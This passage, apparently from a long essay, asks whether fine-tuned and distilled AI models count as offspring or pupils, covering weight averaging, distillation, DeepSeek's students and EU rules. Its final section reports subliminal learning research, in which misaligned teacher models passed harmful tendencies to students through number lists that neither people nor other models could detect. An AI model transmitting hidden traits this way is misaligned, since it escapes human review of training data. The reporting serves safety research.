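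A mixed rule, such as one that treats adapters as growth and full fine-tunes as offspring, can reverse the order. Suppose the three variants that have variants of their own are full fine-tunes and the other seven are adapters, while the rival's four are all full fine-tunes. Under this rule the rival is ahead, with four offspring to three.

| What we count | First base | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring, if all variants are growth | 0 | 0 |
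| Offspring, if all variants are offspring | 10 | 4 |
| Offspring, if only full fine-tunes are offspring | 3 | 4 |
| All descendants, if all variants are offspring | 22 | 4 |

Counting every fine-tuned variant as an offspring is best for studying selection, because the variants differ in ways that later copies inherit. Counting a base model and its variants as one individual suits other purposes, such as finding out how many base models developers have trained from scratch.

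Variants also differ in how likely they are to have variants of their own. Laufer and colleagues report that only two of the 18 models made directly from IBM's Granite 3.1 had any, and both were fine-tunes. Across Hugging Face, quantized models and adapters are much less likely than fine-tunes to have further models made from them.

Even a count that everyone accepts can mislead if it stops too early. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, describes a population of AI systems that design their own successors. The long-run success of a system in this model depends on its "lineage exponent", the average success of its descendants in each generation, combined over many generations as a geometric mean. Two generations are enough to show the idea. The first base had 10 variants, which had 1.2 variants each on average. Suppose the rival's 4 variants go on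 to have 5 each. The geometric means are

$$\sqrt{10 \times 1.2} \approx 3.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{4 \times 5} \approx 4.5$$

The rival now has 20 second-generation models against 12, despite its slower start. Harris measures fitness by the computing resources people give to a system's descendants rather than by the number of files, but the arithmetic is the same. This calculation works only if variants count as offspring, because a single growing individual has no later generations.

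### Averaging two models

Two models of the same design have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so anyone can average them weight by weight. More generally, a mixture of models A and B has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

where $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Researchers test mixtures along this line and report the barrier, which is how far the error of the worst mixture exceeds the average error of A and B. If the barrier is close to zero, every mixture works about as well as the originals. There is no general reason to expect this, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights.

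In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested when two separately trained copies of a network can have their weights mixed to make a working network. They gave several image-recognition networks random weights, made two copies of each, and trained both copies on the same pictures in different random orders. Each copy learned the task, but the mixtures were generally no better than random guessing. The only exception was the smallest network, whose mixtures had an error rate less than a percentage point higher than that of the separate copies.

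The researchers then trained each network for a while before copying it. ResNet-20, a small network, needed only 2,000 of its 63,000 training steps, or about 3%, before its two copies could be trained separately and still give good mixtures at the end. ResNet-50, a larger network trained on ImageNet, needed about 20% of its training. When the researchers gave two of the smaller networks a full course of training after the split, the barrier was the same as before, so the result was not due to later copies having less time to diverge. The copies therefore had to share the early part of training as well as the random starting weights.

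Models fine-tuned from the same base share all of the base's training. Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same base on the same images, but a clear one between two networks trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls a shared pretrained starting point the most important condition for weight averaging to work.

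The rule has exceptions. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tunes of one language model can fall into a few groups separated by barriers. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that longer training also raises the barrier between pairs of adapters, although the barrier stayed moderate even at five times the reference training length. Gilestro's merging experiments suggest that contradictory training harms an averaged model more than distance between the weights does.

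Averaging separately trained models usually fails, partly because the order of a network's units is arbitrary. A unit that responds to vertical edges might be number 5 in one network and number 900 in another. Averaging the two networks would combine the first network's number 5 with an unrelated unit in the second. A researcher can reorder the units of one network, along with their connections, without changing what that network does. Language models also allow other rearrangements of this kind, including rotations of the numbers that pass from layer to layer.

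Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used such rearrangements to align separately trained language models. For Pythia models with a billion weights, alignment reduced the barrier from 4.60 to 0.23. If the units are the usual logarithmic ones, the worst unaligned mixture gave the correct next token about a hundredth of the probability the originals did, and the worst aligned mixture gave it about four fifths. The barrier also stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, but it was much higher for a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, from the same series as Olmo 3, so alignment does not always work.

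Width can even make alignment unnecessary. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) separately trained small image networks with layers up to 32 times their normal width, then averaged them without any reordering. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points. They explain that, at such widths, the averaged model behaves as if the two originals were pooling their answers. Their tests used simple pictures, and the effect does not extend to all large models, as Li and Shen's unaligned language models show. Still, the result shows that two models can average well without sharing an origin.

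### One individual or close kin?

Averaging two fine-tunes is a poor test of whether they are the same individual. If the average works as well as either model, the two models' parts still correspond, much as they do in two snapshots of one training run. But if A is the same individual as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C, and averaging doesn't have to work like this. Frankle and colleagues treated any rise in error below two percentage points as no barrier, so A might pass with B, and B with C, while A and C fail.

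The test also does not measure whether the models are still connected in any way. Two companies could fine-tune one base model in different countries for different customers, and averaging the two models might still work. Aspen roots can likewise join trees that grew from different seeds, so the ability to join does not show that two things were originally one.

Averaging is more useful as evidence of kinship. Because the order of the units is arbitrary, two separately trained networks are very unlikely to have the same order by chance. Two fine-tunes of the same base have the same order because both inherited it. Biologists similarly use harmless mutations to work out which flowering cherries came from the same cutting. A failed average doesn't rule out descent, because somebody could shuffle a fine-tune's units, which would spoil the average without changing the model's behavior. Averaging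 also can't show which model came first, or whether the two are parent and child or siblings.

### Why siblings can resemble each other more than their parent

Laufer and colleagues' finding that siblings are more alike than parent and child is based on the labels that developers attach to models. The researchers counted how often each term occurs in each model's labels, gave rare terms more weight, and compared the results. If each fine-tune changed at random, two fine-tunes of the same model would usually differ more from each other than either did from the original.

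Part of the explanation is that developers change the labels in the same directions. In about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the two models had different licenses. A single ordering of the most common licenses, mostly from restrictive commercial licenses to more permissive ones, accounted for 84% of the changes. Fine-tunes also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, often only English, and their descriptions were about half as long.

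Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from the labeling system. Fine-tunes on Hugging Face carry a tag naming the model they came from, so two siblings can share a tag that their parent lacks. About 30% of derived models have descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that many siblings share template text.

Neyshabur and colleagues' measurements make it possible to check whether the weights follow the same pattern. Suppose two fine-tunes each lie at a distance $d$ from their base, and the directions in which they moved differ by an angle $\varphi$. The distance between them is

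$$s = 2d \sin\frac{\varphi}{2}$$

Unrelated directions among millions of weights are almost always close to 90° apart, which would make the distance between siblings, $s$, about 1.4 times their distance from the parent, $d$. The siblings are closer to each other than to the parent only if the angle is below 60°. For the photographs, $d$ was 165 and $s$ was 193, so the angle was about 72°. For the X-rays, $d$ was 237 and $s$ was 200, so the angle was about 50°. Both pairs of siblings moved partly in the same direction, but only the X-ray pair were closer to each other than to the parent. The results for clip art and sketches were like those for photographs.

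The networks' responses to pictures were closer to Laufer's pattern. In one early group of layers, two networks fine-tuned on X-rays had a similarity score of 0.82 with each other but only 0.46 with their base. This is unsurprising because both had trained on the same X-rays, whereas siblings on Hugging Face often have different tasks. Whether siblings are more alike than parent and child therefore depends on the training data and on what we measure.

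Laufer and colleagues treat the shared changes as mutation, but development could produce the same pattern. Two butterflies resemble each other more than either resembles a caterpillar, because both have been through the same change. A stored base model is like a caterpillar kept beside the butterflies. If fine-tuning is copying followed by development, we should expect sibling models to resemble each other more than they resemble the base.

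The two interpretations differ about the next generation. A butterfly's offspring start again as caterpillars, but a model fine-tuned from a fine-tune starts with its parent's final weights, not those of the base model. Laufer and colleagues found that models two generations apart were less alike than models one generation apart, as we would expect if changes accumulate. A line of fine-tunes is therefore not a life cycle that returns to the same stage each generation, even if each fine-tune develops after it is copied.

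### Inheriting what a model has learned

People make a new model by copying the weights that hold what the old one learned, but a skill that a mother learns does not pass to her children through her genes. A model would therefore score 0 on Godfrey-Smith's measure of how separate the reproductive line is from the rest of the body. Plants can also pass on mutations that arise in their growing tips. Those mutations are accidental, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights to improve performance on a chosen task.

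The early 19th-century biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck argued that offspring inherit what their parents acquire during life. Biologists have largely rejected this idea for animals and plants, but Gilestro observes that a weight file makes such inheritance trivial. In his experiment with inherited adapters, each generation learned one new skill. In lines that did not have to merge with others every generation, accuracy on the first skill was 0.85 at the start and 0.88 after six generations. Part of this retention came from practice rather than inheritance through the weights, because every new model trained on 150 examples of older skills alongside 300 examples of the new one. The experiment shows that a line can keep a skill, but not how much it would have kept without that practice.

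Hintze uses "Lamarckian self-modification" for a language model that copies its own weights and then fine-tunes the copy on text that is also inherited and varied. Hintze did not test this method. Ordinary fine-tuning is Lamarckian in that the new model starts with what the old one learned, but it is not self-modification, because people choose the data and run the training.

Hintze contrasts such a lineage with Darwinian evolution, but it can also undergo selection, which can act on heritable differences whether they arose by accident or by learning. If people fine-tune a hundred copies of a model in different ways and build further models from the five best, they are selecting among acquired traits.

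Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, combine the two in a mathematical model. In the Darwinian version, individuals keep the behavior they inherit, and a population adapts only as its best members become more common. This can take a long time if they are rare at first. If the best variant doubles its numbers relative to the rest in each generation, it needs about 10 generations to reach half the population when it starts as one in a thousand, and about 20 when it starts as one in a million. In the Lamarckian version, individuals also learn and pass on their improvements, so adaptation no longer depends on a rare type spreading. Lo and Zhao find that this is faster if the learning is effective enough.

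Whether a fine-tuned model inherits what its base learned depends on whether we count it as a new individual. If a laboratory trains its only copy of a model further, the model keeps what it learned before, but that is memory rather than inheritance. If the laboratory also keeps the base model, the same weights in the new variant are an inherited trait. Lamarck's idea that acquired traits can be inherited therefore applies only when there is both a parent and an offspring.

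### When the law counts a new provider

European regulators also have to decide when fine-tuning changes a model enough to matter legally. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting how they work. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, the Act allows for people modifying or fine-tuning such models into new ones, but does not specify when someone who does so becomes a provider. The Commission addressed this in its 2025 guidelines.

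According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this figure as indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines also give substitute thresholds for cases where the modifier cannot know or estimate how much computation the original took.

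If training a base model took 900 units of computation, the one-third rule makes an outside company a provider when its fine-tuning uses more than 300. Most fine-tuning is well below that threshold. For the larger Olmo 3 model, all the work after base training took roughly a fifth as long as the base training, although time is only a rough guide to computation.

Whether further training creates a new model in law also depends on who does it. Another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), explains that the threshold applies only to outsiders. If the original provider trains its model further, or has somebody else do so on its behalf, it remains the same model in law, however much computation the training takes. If the provider of a base model and another company each used 350 units of computation to train that base and arrived at identical weights, the original provider would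 still have its old model, while the other company would be the provider of a new one.

This makes more sense as a way to assign duties. It would make no sense as biology, since identical files made in the same way from the same source must have the same ancestry. The original provider is already responsible for its model, so the law doesn't need to assign responsibility again when that company trains it further. An outsider that makes a major change may know things about the result that the original provider does not, and Orrick notes that the outsider's duties cover only the modification.

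Computation is easier to measure than change, but the amount used in training doesn't determine how much a model's behavior changes or whether later copies inherit the change. A short fine-tune can teach a model to refuse certain requests while staying below the legal threshold for computation, and thousands of later models can inherit that behavior. Family law similarly separates responsibility from descent, since adoption gives a child new legal parents without changing who the biological parents are.

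## Distilled students: offspring or pupils

A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's weights, so there is little doubt about its origin. A distilled model may share no weights with the model it learned from. Engineers call the new model the student and the original the teacher, which suggests that the new model is a pupil rather than an offspring. But only some distilled models resemble human pupils, who exist before their first lesson, learn from many people, and forget or reject part of what they hear.

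### Soft targets

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and standard form. It begins with insects, which have one body for feeding as larvae and another for traveling and breeding as adults. Developers likewise want a large, slow model for extracting patterns from data and a small, fast one for serving the public. The comparison explains why anyone would want two models, but it doesn't fit our question, because a caterpillar becomes a single butterfly, while a teacher model survives distillation and can have any number of students.

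The same paper suggests why distillation had seemed strange. People tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could move to a network of a different shape. Hinton and colleagues propose that the knowledge is the mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, a second network has the same knowledge if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever its weights.

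An image-recognition network gives a probability to every possible label, including the wrong ones. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the network is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely still to mistake it for a carrot. These proportions contain information about what resembles what that the label "BMW" alone lacks. The student trains to match all of the probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues call soft targets.

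Probabilities very close to zero have almost no effect on training, so the researchers first even them out with a number $T$ called the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score for option $i$, and $T$ is the temperature. In ordinary use $T = 1$, and a higher $T$ brings the probabilities closer together. The student trains at the same high temperature used to produce the teacher's targets, then uses $T = 1$ after training.

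Suppose a teacher receives a picture of a handwritten 2 and gives the options 2, 3 and 7 scores of 6, 2 and 0. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%, and at $T = 4$ they are 63%, 23% and 14%. An untrained student gives each option a probability of one third. Training only on the correct label would raise its score for 2 and lower its scores for 3 and 7 by equal amounts. With the teacher's $T = 4$ probabilities as soft targets, each score changes in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the teacher's. The gap is 0.10 for the 3 and 0.19 for the 7, so the score for 7 falls almost twice as much. The student has begun to learn that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

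Training also needs a single number for how far the student is from the teacher. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, but it depends on which set comes first. In the forward version $p$ is the teacher and $q$ the student, and in the reverse version they change places. We can compare the new student with another that has nearly ruled out the 7:

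| | 2 | 3 | 7 | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher at $T = 4$ | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | | |
| New student | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Student that neglects the 7 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The forward version favors the new student because it heavily penalizes leaving out anything the teacher might produce, while the reverse version favors the other student because it mainly penalizes outputs the teacher rarely produces. When a student can't match the teacher exactly, its developers' choice of version therefore determines which part of the teacher's behavior it ends up with.

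Hinton and colleagues' teacher network made 67 errors on a standard set of handwritten digits. A smaller student network made 146 errors when trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's soft targets. The student gained much of the benefit of the teacher's training on images shifted by up to two pixels, although its own training included no shifted images.

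### Learning from text

At every position, a language model chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can use them as soft targets at each position. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a simpler option that needs only the teacher's text. The student trains on the teacher's answers with the ordinary training step, which treats each token the teacher happened to choose as the correct one.

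Both methods have a weakness when the student learns only from texts that another model or a person wrote. The student practices continuing good text, but in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. Suppose it makes one mistake in every 1,000 tokens. A passage of 100 tokens would then contain 0.1 mistakes on average. But if one mistake makes every later token bad too, the average rises to about five bad tokens. In this worst case, the number of bad tokens grows with the square of the passage's length.

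In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues had the student write the text and used the teacher only to grade it. At each position, the teacher gave probabilities for the next word based on what the student had written so far. The teacher had 3 billion weights, and the students had 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over the students, the gains in summarizing, translation and arithmetic were 1.7 to 2.1 times as large as with older distillation methods.

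Many laboratories now use some form of this method. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which each token the student writes is scored by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for it to the student's. If our three digits were three possible next tokens, the new student would score $\ln(0.63/0.33) \approx 0.63$ for writing 2 and $\ln(0.14/0.33) \approx -0.87$ for writing 7. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The average of these scores over the student's own choices, with the sign reversed, is the reverse divergence of 0.20 in the table.

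Grading a student's output works only if the output is good enough to grade. Agarwal and colleagues assume a student that can already write adequately, in contrast to one with random weights. The students in this kind of distillation are therefore models that somebody has already trained.

### New networks, trained models and copies

A student that starts from new random weights has to develop all its abilities in training. Hinton and colleagues' small digit network started this way, as did the 8,500-weight network that learned from much larger teachers of a different design. Both made a fresh start in the sense that matters for models, because they had no structure from earlier training. If such a student has a parent model, it must be the teacher.

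A student that is already a trained model existed before the teacher was involved, and could already serve as the source of other models. Distillation changes weights the student already had, much as a prion refolds an existing protein. The training is fine-tuning on data that another model wrote or graded. If the laboratory trains a copy of the student and keeps the original, copying creates the new individual, and the teacher only influences how it develops.

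A model can also learn from a copy of itself. The copy has no extra knowledge, but Song and Zheng describe several ways to give it an advantage. In one, the copy acting as teacher is given a problem and a worked solution, while the student is given only the problem. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher grades it using the solution. After enough of this training, the student does better without the solution. A person who checks practice problems against an answer key improves in roughly the same way, and nobody would call that reproduction.

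One of these methods makes the words "parent" and "teacher" especially hard to match up. After each step, the developers replace the teacher's weights with a running average:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

Here $\bar\theta$ stands for the teacher's weights, $\theta$ for the student's, and $m$ is slightly less than 1. With $m = 0.99$, the teacher's new weights are 99% its old ones and 1% the student's. The student passes weights to the teacher and receives predictions from it. If passing on either were enough to make a model a parent, each would be the other's parent. It is simpler to say that one model is developing and that the method uses two files. Song and Zheng report that the average works as a compromise, since a teacher that never changes is stable but weaker, and one that is always identical to the student makes training unstable.

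Sometimes the teacher is an earlier checkpoint. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the developers of the language model Nemotron 3 Ultra used one to preserve skills that training by other teachers could have weakened. This too is part of developing a single model.

### The parents of DeepSeek's distilled models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, along with six smaller models. According to DeepSeek-AI's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series on about 800,000 examples. These students were trained only on the text of the examples, without soft targets. The scores below are the percentages of questions they got right on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a set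 of PhD-level science questions.

| Starting weights | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 |

R1 itself scored 79.8 on AIME and 71.5 on GPQA Diamond.

People value all six models for their R1-style reasoning, but DeepSeek's account of the training examples makes it harder to call R1 their parent. About 600,000 of the examples contain reasoning, and they came from a checkpoint that DeepSeek had trained by reward before it made the final R1. The company collected several answers to each problem, kept only the correct ones, and filtered out answers that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and came from the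 data and methods behind DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model.

DeepSeek used the same collection to train R1, fine-tuning the V3 base model on the examples and then training the result further with reinforcement learning. So R1, like the six smaller models, got its starting weights from one model and its training examples from another. Strictly speaking, they are fellow pupils, though R1 had much more training afterwards.

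The obvious candidates for parent are therefore the base model that supplied the weights and the DeepSeek models that supplied the training examples. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* defines parentage by weights alone, which gives Qwen models four of the six children, Llama models two and DeepSeek's models none. If the source of the training examples counts instead, DeepSeek's models have all six. Anyone comparing the fitness of these models would get opposite results from the two rules.

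DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen base by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's examples, for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, while the distilled one scored 72.6%. Training on the teacher's examples therefore gave the student something that long reinforcement learning alone had not.

The student doesn't necessarily get more of its ability from DeepSeek than from Qwen. The examples average 5,355 tokens and total about 4.3 billion. The first stage of training for Olmo 3 7B used nearly 6 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many. A new network trained only on the examples, even with the two or three passes that DeepSeek made, probably wouldn't become a capable general model. Distillation worked because the students could already read, calculate and write programs.

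All six students in the table were fine-tuned on the same data, but their AIME scores ranged from 28.9 to 72.6. Size explains much of the range but not all of it, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama student did slightly worse on AIME than a Qwen student less than half its size, though it did better on GPQA. The two base models had different earlier training, and DeepSeek used different settings for them, so we can't say exactly what caused the gap.

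If "mainly", in Godfrey-Smith's starting analysis, means the source of most of what the model can do, the parent is the Qwen or Llama model. At least one trait, writing long chains of reasoning before answering, comes from DeepSeek's checkpoint. That doesn't make the checkpoint a parent, just as a piano teacher doesn't become a girl's parent by shaping how she plays. The six are best described as descendants of Qwen and Llama models and pupils of a DeepSeek model.

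### Distillation as culture

Griesemer uses material overlap to separate biological from cultural evolution, so all distillation would count as cultural on his account. But so would downloading an exact copy, which hardly resembles teaching. We need to look at other features of how people learn from each other to see where distillation is like culture.

Models can learn from many teachers, as people learn from many others besides their parents. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks separately and distilled their averaged predictions into a single student network. The student was right for 60.8% of short stretches of sound, compared with 61.1% for the averaged predictions and 58.9% for a single ordinary network. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with twelve specialist teachers. Each prompt goes to just one of them, as pupils go to different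 teachers for different subjects. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

There is more than one way to combine two teachers' probabilities for the same response. Suppose one teacher gives a response a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.001, with the rest going to a single alternative. The ordinary average is about 0.30. If we multiply the two probabilities, take the square root, and rescale so that both options add up to 1, the response gets only about 0.04. Song and Zheng report that, for whole responses, the forward divergence leads to the first kind of mixture and the reverse divergence to the second. With the second kind, one teacher can nearly block what another teaches, whereas a biological parent can't block the other parent's contribution to a child in this way.

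Learners in a culture also exist before they are taught, and they can learn from their peers or from the young. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) trained the smallest of DeepSeek's six students further, using three 7-billion-weight models as teachers, one of which was another of the six. If every teacher were a parent, the smallest student would now be the child of its fellow pupil. Weaker models can also help teach stronger ones. Song and Zheng describe a method that compares two small models, one better than the other, and trains a stronger model to change its own predictions in the direction of the difference.

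Like a pupil, a distilled model learns only part of what its teacher offers. Developers choose which of the teacher's answers to train it on, as DeepSeek did when it discarded wrong ones. Some subjects also take up more of the training data than others. In one project that Song and Zheng cite, questions about following instructions made up a fifth of the prompts but only 1% of the training tokens, because the answers in mathematics and programming were so much longer.

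What a student learns also depends on its own limits. If its size and amount of training are fixed, better teachers help up to a point, beyond which they make the student worse. Song and Zheng also cite work in which students closely imitated a teacher's style of answering without gaining the teacher's competence. Nobody fully controls what students learn, since they sometimes acquire a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) study this effect, called subliminal learning, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*.

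### What happens in a chain of learners

A pupil can become a teacher, so we can ask what survives after many rounds of teaching. Researchers on the evolution of language call this process iterated learning, in which each person learns from examples the last one produced and then produces examples for the next. Hintze cites a mathematical analysis by Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish (2007) and laboratory experiments by Simon Kirby and colleagues (2008) for the finding that what is passed on drifts toward what learners find easy and away from what the first teacher knew.

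An invented example shows why. Suppose a language can form its past tense in a regular or an irregular way. Learners who hear the regular form learn it correctly 99% of the time, and those who hear the irregular form do so 90% of the time. Any learner who makes a mistake adopts the other form and passes it on. In a chain that starts with the irregular form, the chance that it is still in use is 90% after one learner, 37% after ten and 18% after twenty. In the long run, the chance that the irregular form is in use settles at 1 in 11, whichever form the chain starts with.

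The final result depends only on the learners' two error rates, not on how the chain began. Learners use the regular form 99% of the time if their teacher is regular and 10% of the time if their teacher is irregular, so heritability, measured as the slope that relates learners to teachers, is $0.99 - 0.10 = 0.89$. That is high for one generation, but across $n$ generations the slope is $0.89^n$, which is 0.31 after ten and 0.10 after twenty. With exact copies of a file, the slope stays at 1 over any number of generations.

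Selection could slow or reverse the drift. If people kept only the learners who used the irregular form, the form would survive. DeepSeek's filtering for correct answers is the same kind of selection, applied to lessons instead of learners. Chains of models tend to lose rare material when nobody adds fresh data or removes mistakes, which researchers call model collapse.

### Teaching a new network everything

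Hintze also tested how much one model can pass to another by teaching alone. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a language model with 600 million weights. The child had the same design but new random weights, and it trained only on text that the parent had written. The parent started each passage from only the marker that separates documents, so its own tendencies determined the topic. The child learned to match the parent's full set of next-token probabilities at each position.

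Hintze measured several children, which had learned from between 25 million and 2 billion tokens, plus a final stretch of training 20% as long. To compare a child with its parent on seven standard tests, he used the share of the parent's margin over chance:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{child's score} - \text{chance}}{\text{parent's score} - \text{chance}}$$

For instance, guessing gets 25% on a test with four choices. If the parent gets 70% and the child 40%, the child has recovered 15 of the parent's 45 points above chance, or one third. The child trained on 2 billion tokens recovered about a third on average, while its parent had trained on roughly 36 trillion, about 18,000 times as many. To know how much of this recovery came from the parent in particular, we would need to compare the child with a new network trained on the same amount of human writing.

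The child agreed with its parent less often the further a text was from the parent's own. It was also more likely to keep the facts the parent had the highest confidence in. We would expect this pattern of loss at the first step of a drifting chain, but one generation can't show where the chain would lead.

Hintze had added a short program to the training data, with instructions for writing lessons and training a new network on them, and the child did inherit this almost perfectly. From about 1 billion tokens on, most of the child's copies worked, and many were exact. So the same child can inherit a repeated text very accurately even though it inherits its parent's general knowledge very poorly.

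The experiment is good evidence about children taught on up to 2 billion tokens, but weak evidence about those taught on more. Hintze's best-fitting curve for recovery levels off at 0.41 ± 0.09, which would leave even a child taught on 100 billion tokens well short of its parent. But he notes that a straight line, which has no ceiling, fits the results equally well. He also writes that a child taught on 10 billion tokens would know about two thirds of what its parent knows. If recovery levels off at 0.41, that figure must use a different measure, which he does not specify in that passage.

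### A student with only one teacher

Hintze's child network is a new individual, of the same kind as one earlier individual, and it has its abilities mainly because of that individual. This is almost word for word how Godfrey-Smith describes an offspring. Without its parent, the network would have had no text to learn from and nothing to match, and its output would have remained noise. A schoolchild depends less on her school. She can already walk and talk when she starts, and if the school closed she would learn many of the same things at another.

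Random starting weights are not enough to put a student in this position. Hinton and colleagues' digit network started from random weights, but it learned from the correct labels as well as from the teacher. With the labels alone, it classified 98.5% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and adding the teacher raised that to 99.3%. So most of what the student could do came from pictures and labels that people had prepared.

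The teacher had a much larger role in another of their experiments, in which they removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training set. The student still received the teacher's ratings of how much each of the other digits looked like a 3. In the test it misread 133 of the 1,010 threes, mostly because it had learned that the answer was almost never 3. When the researchers raised its overall tendency to answer 3, it misread only 14. They chose the size of this correction by its effect on the test results, so those results supplied a little information about threes. Nearly everything else the student learned about the shape of a 3 must have come from the probabilities the teacher assigned to pictures of other digits.

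A natural objection to calling a distilled student offspring is that it receives only the teacher's outputs, which don't determine its weights. The student may have a different design and a hundredth as many weights, and even a student of the same design could match the teacher's answers with a quite different internal arrangement. In a retrovirus, by contrast, the parent's sequence determines the offspring's sequence unit by unit, even though no matter passes between them. Distillation is more like a boy learning long division, since no part of his teacher's brain determines how his own neurons connect. By this reasoning, a model with one teacher is still a pupil, though an unusually dependent one.

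Whether this reply is correct depends on what we expect an offspring to inherit. If it must inherit the arrangement of weights, the reply is correct and no distilled student is an offspring of its teacher. But Hinton and colleagues view knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which suggests another standard. That standard is more useful for studying selection, because people choose models for what they do. It requires outputs to pass from one model to the next. In practice, though, a limited set of outputs covers only part of the mapping. Hintze's child had 2 billion tokens of its parent's text, but its margin over chance was only about a third of its parent's.

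A student that starts with random weights and learns from a single teacher can count as the teacher's offspring on Godfrey-Smith's permissive view, though the inheritance may be poor. It fails Griesemer's test of material overlap, as every model does. But it fits his requirement of development far better than an exact copy does, because it must train before it can be a useful source of further models. The case for calling it offspring weakens as correct labels, other teachers or an earlier model's weights contribute more. DeepSeek's six students started with all the weights of capable models, so "pupil" is the right word for them.

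## Hidden traits passed from teacher to student: does it take a shared initialization?

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from apparently unrelated data. The first experiments suggested that this works only if both models started from the same weights. Ordinary teaching has no such limit, since any capable model can learn long division from another model's worked examples. If subliminal learning does require the same starting weights, then passing on a trait this way would be a sign of common descent.

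### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers in a strict format, such as "285, 574, 384", so no word about owls could remain. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these numbers, without the instruction, and asked it in many different ways about its favorite animal. It named owls much more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

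Training on any list of numbers might change a model's answers, so the researchers also trained a student on numbers that the same model generated without the instruction to favor an animal or tree. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

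The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through mathematics problems, and it extended to harmful traits. Some teachers were misaligned, meaning they tended to give harmful answers, and their students did too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Other language models could not reliably detect the traits in the data, and neither could the researchers when they read many examples.

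The alteration to the teacher reappeared in the student, which is good evidence of inheritance. But the trait usually did not pass between different base models. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student, and most pairs of different GPT models failed as well. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint. If so, the exception supports the claim that transfer requires a shared initialization, but OpenAI's training history is private, so the shared checkpoint is an inference.

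### One training step

Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, cannot move the student away from the teacher. The proof is short when the loss is the squared difference between their outputs. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) works through this case for small networks.

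Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. The student's loss is

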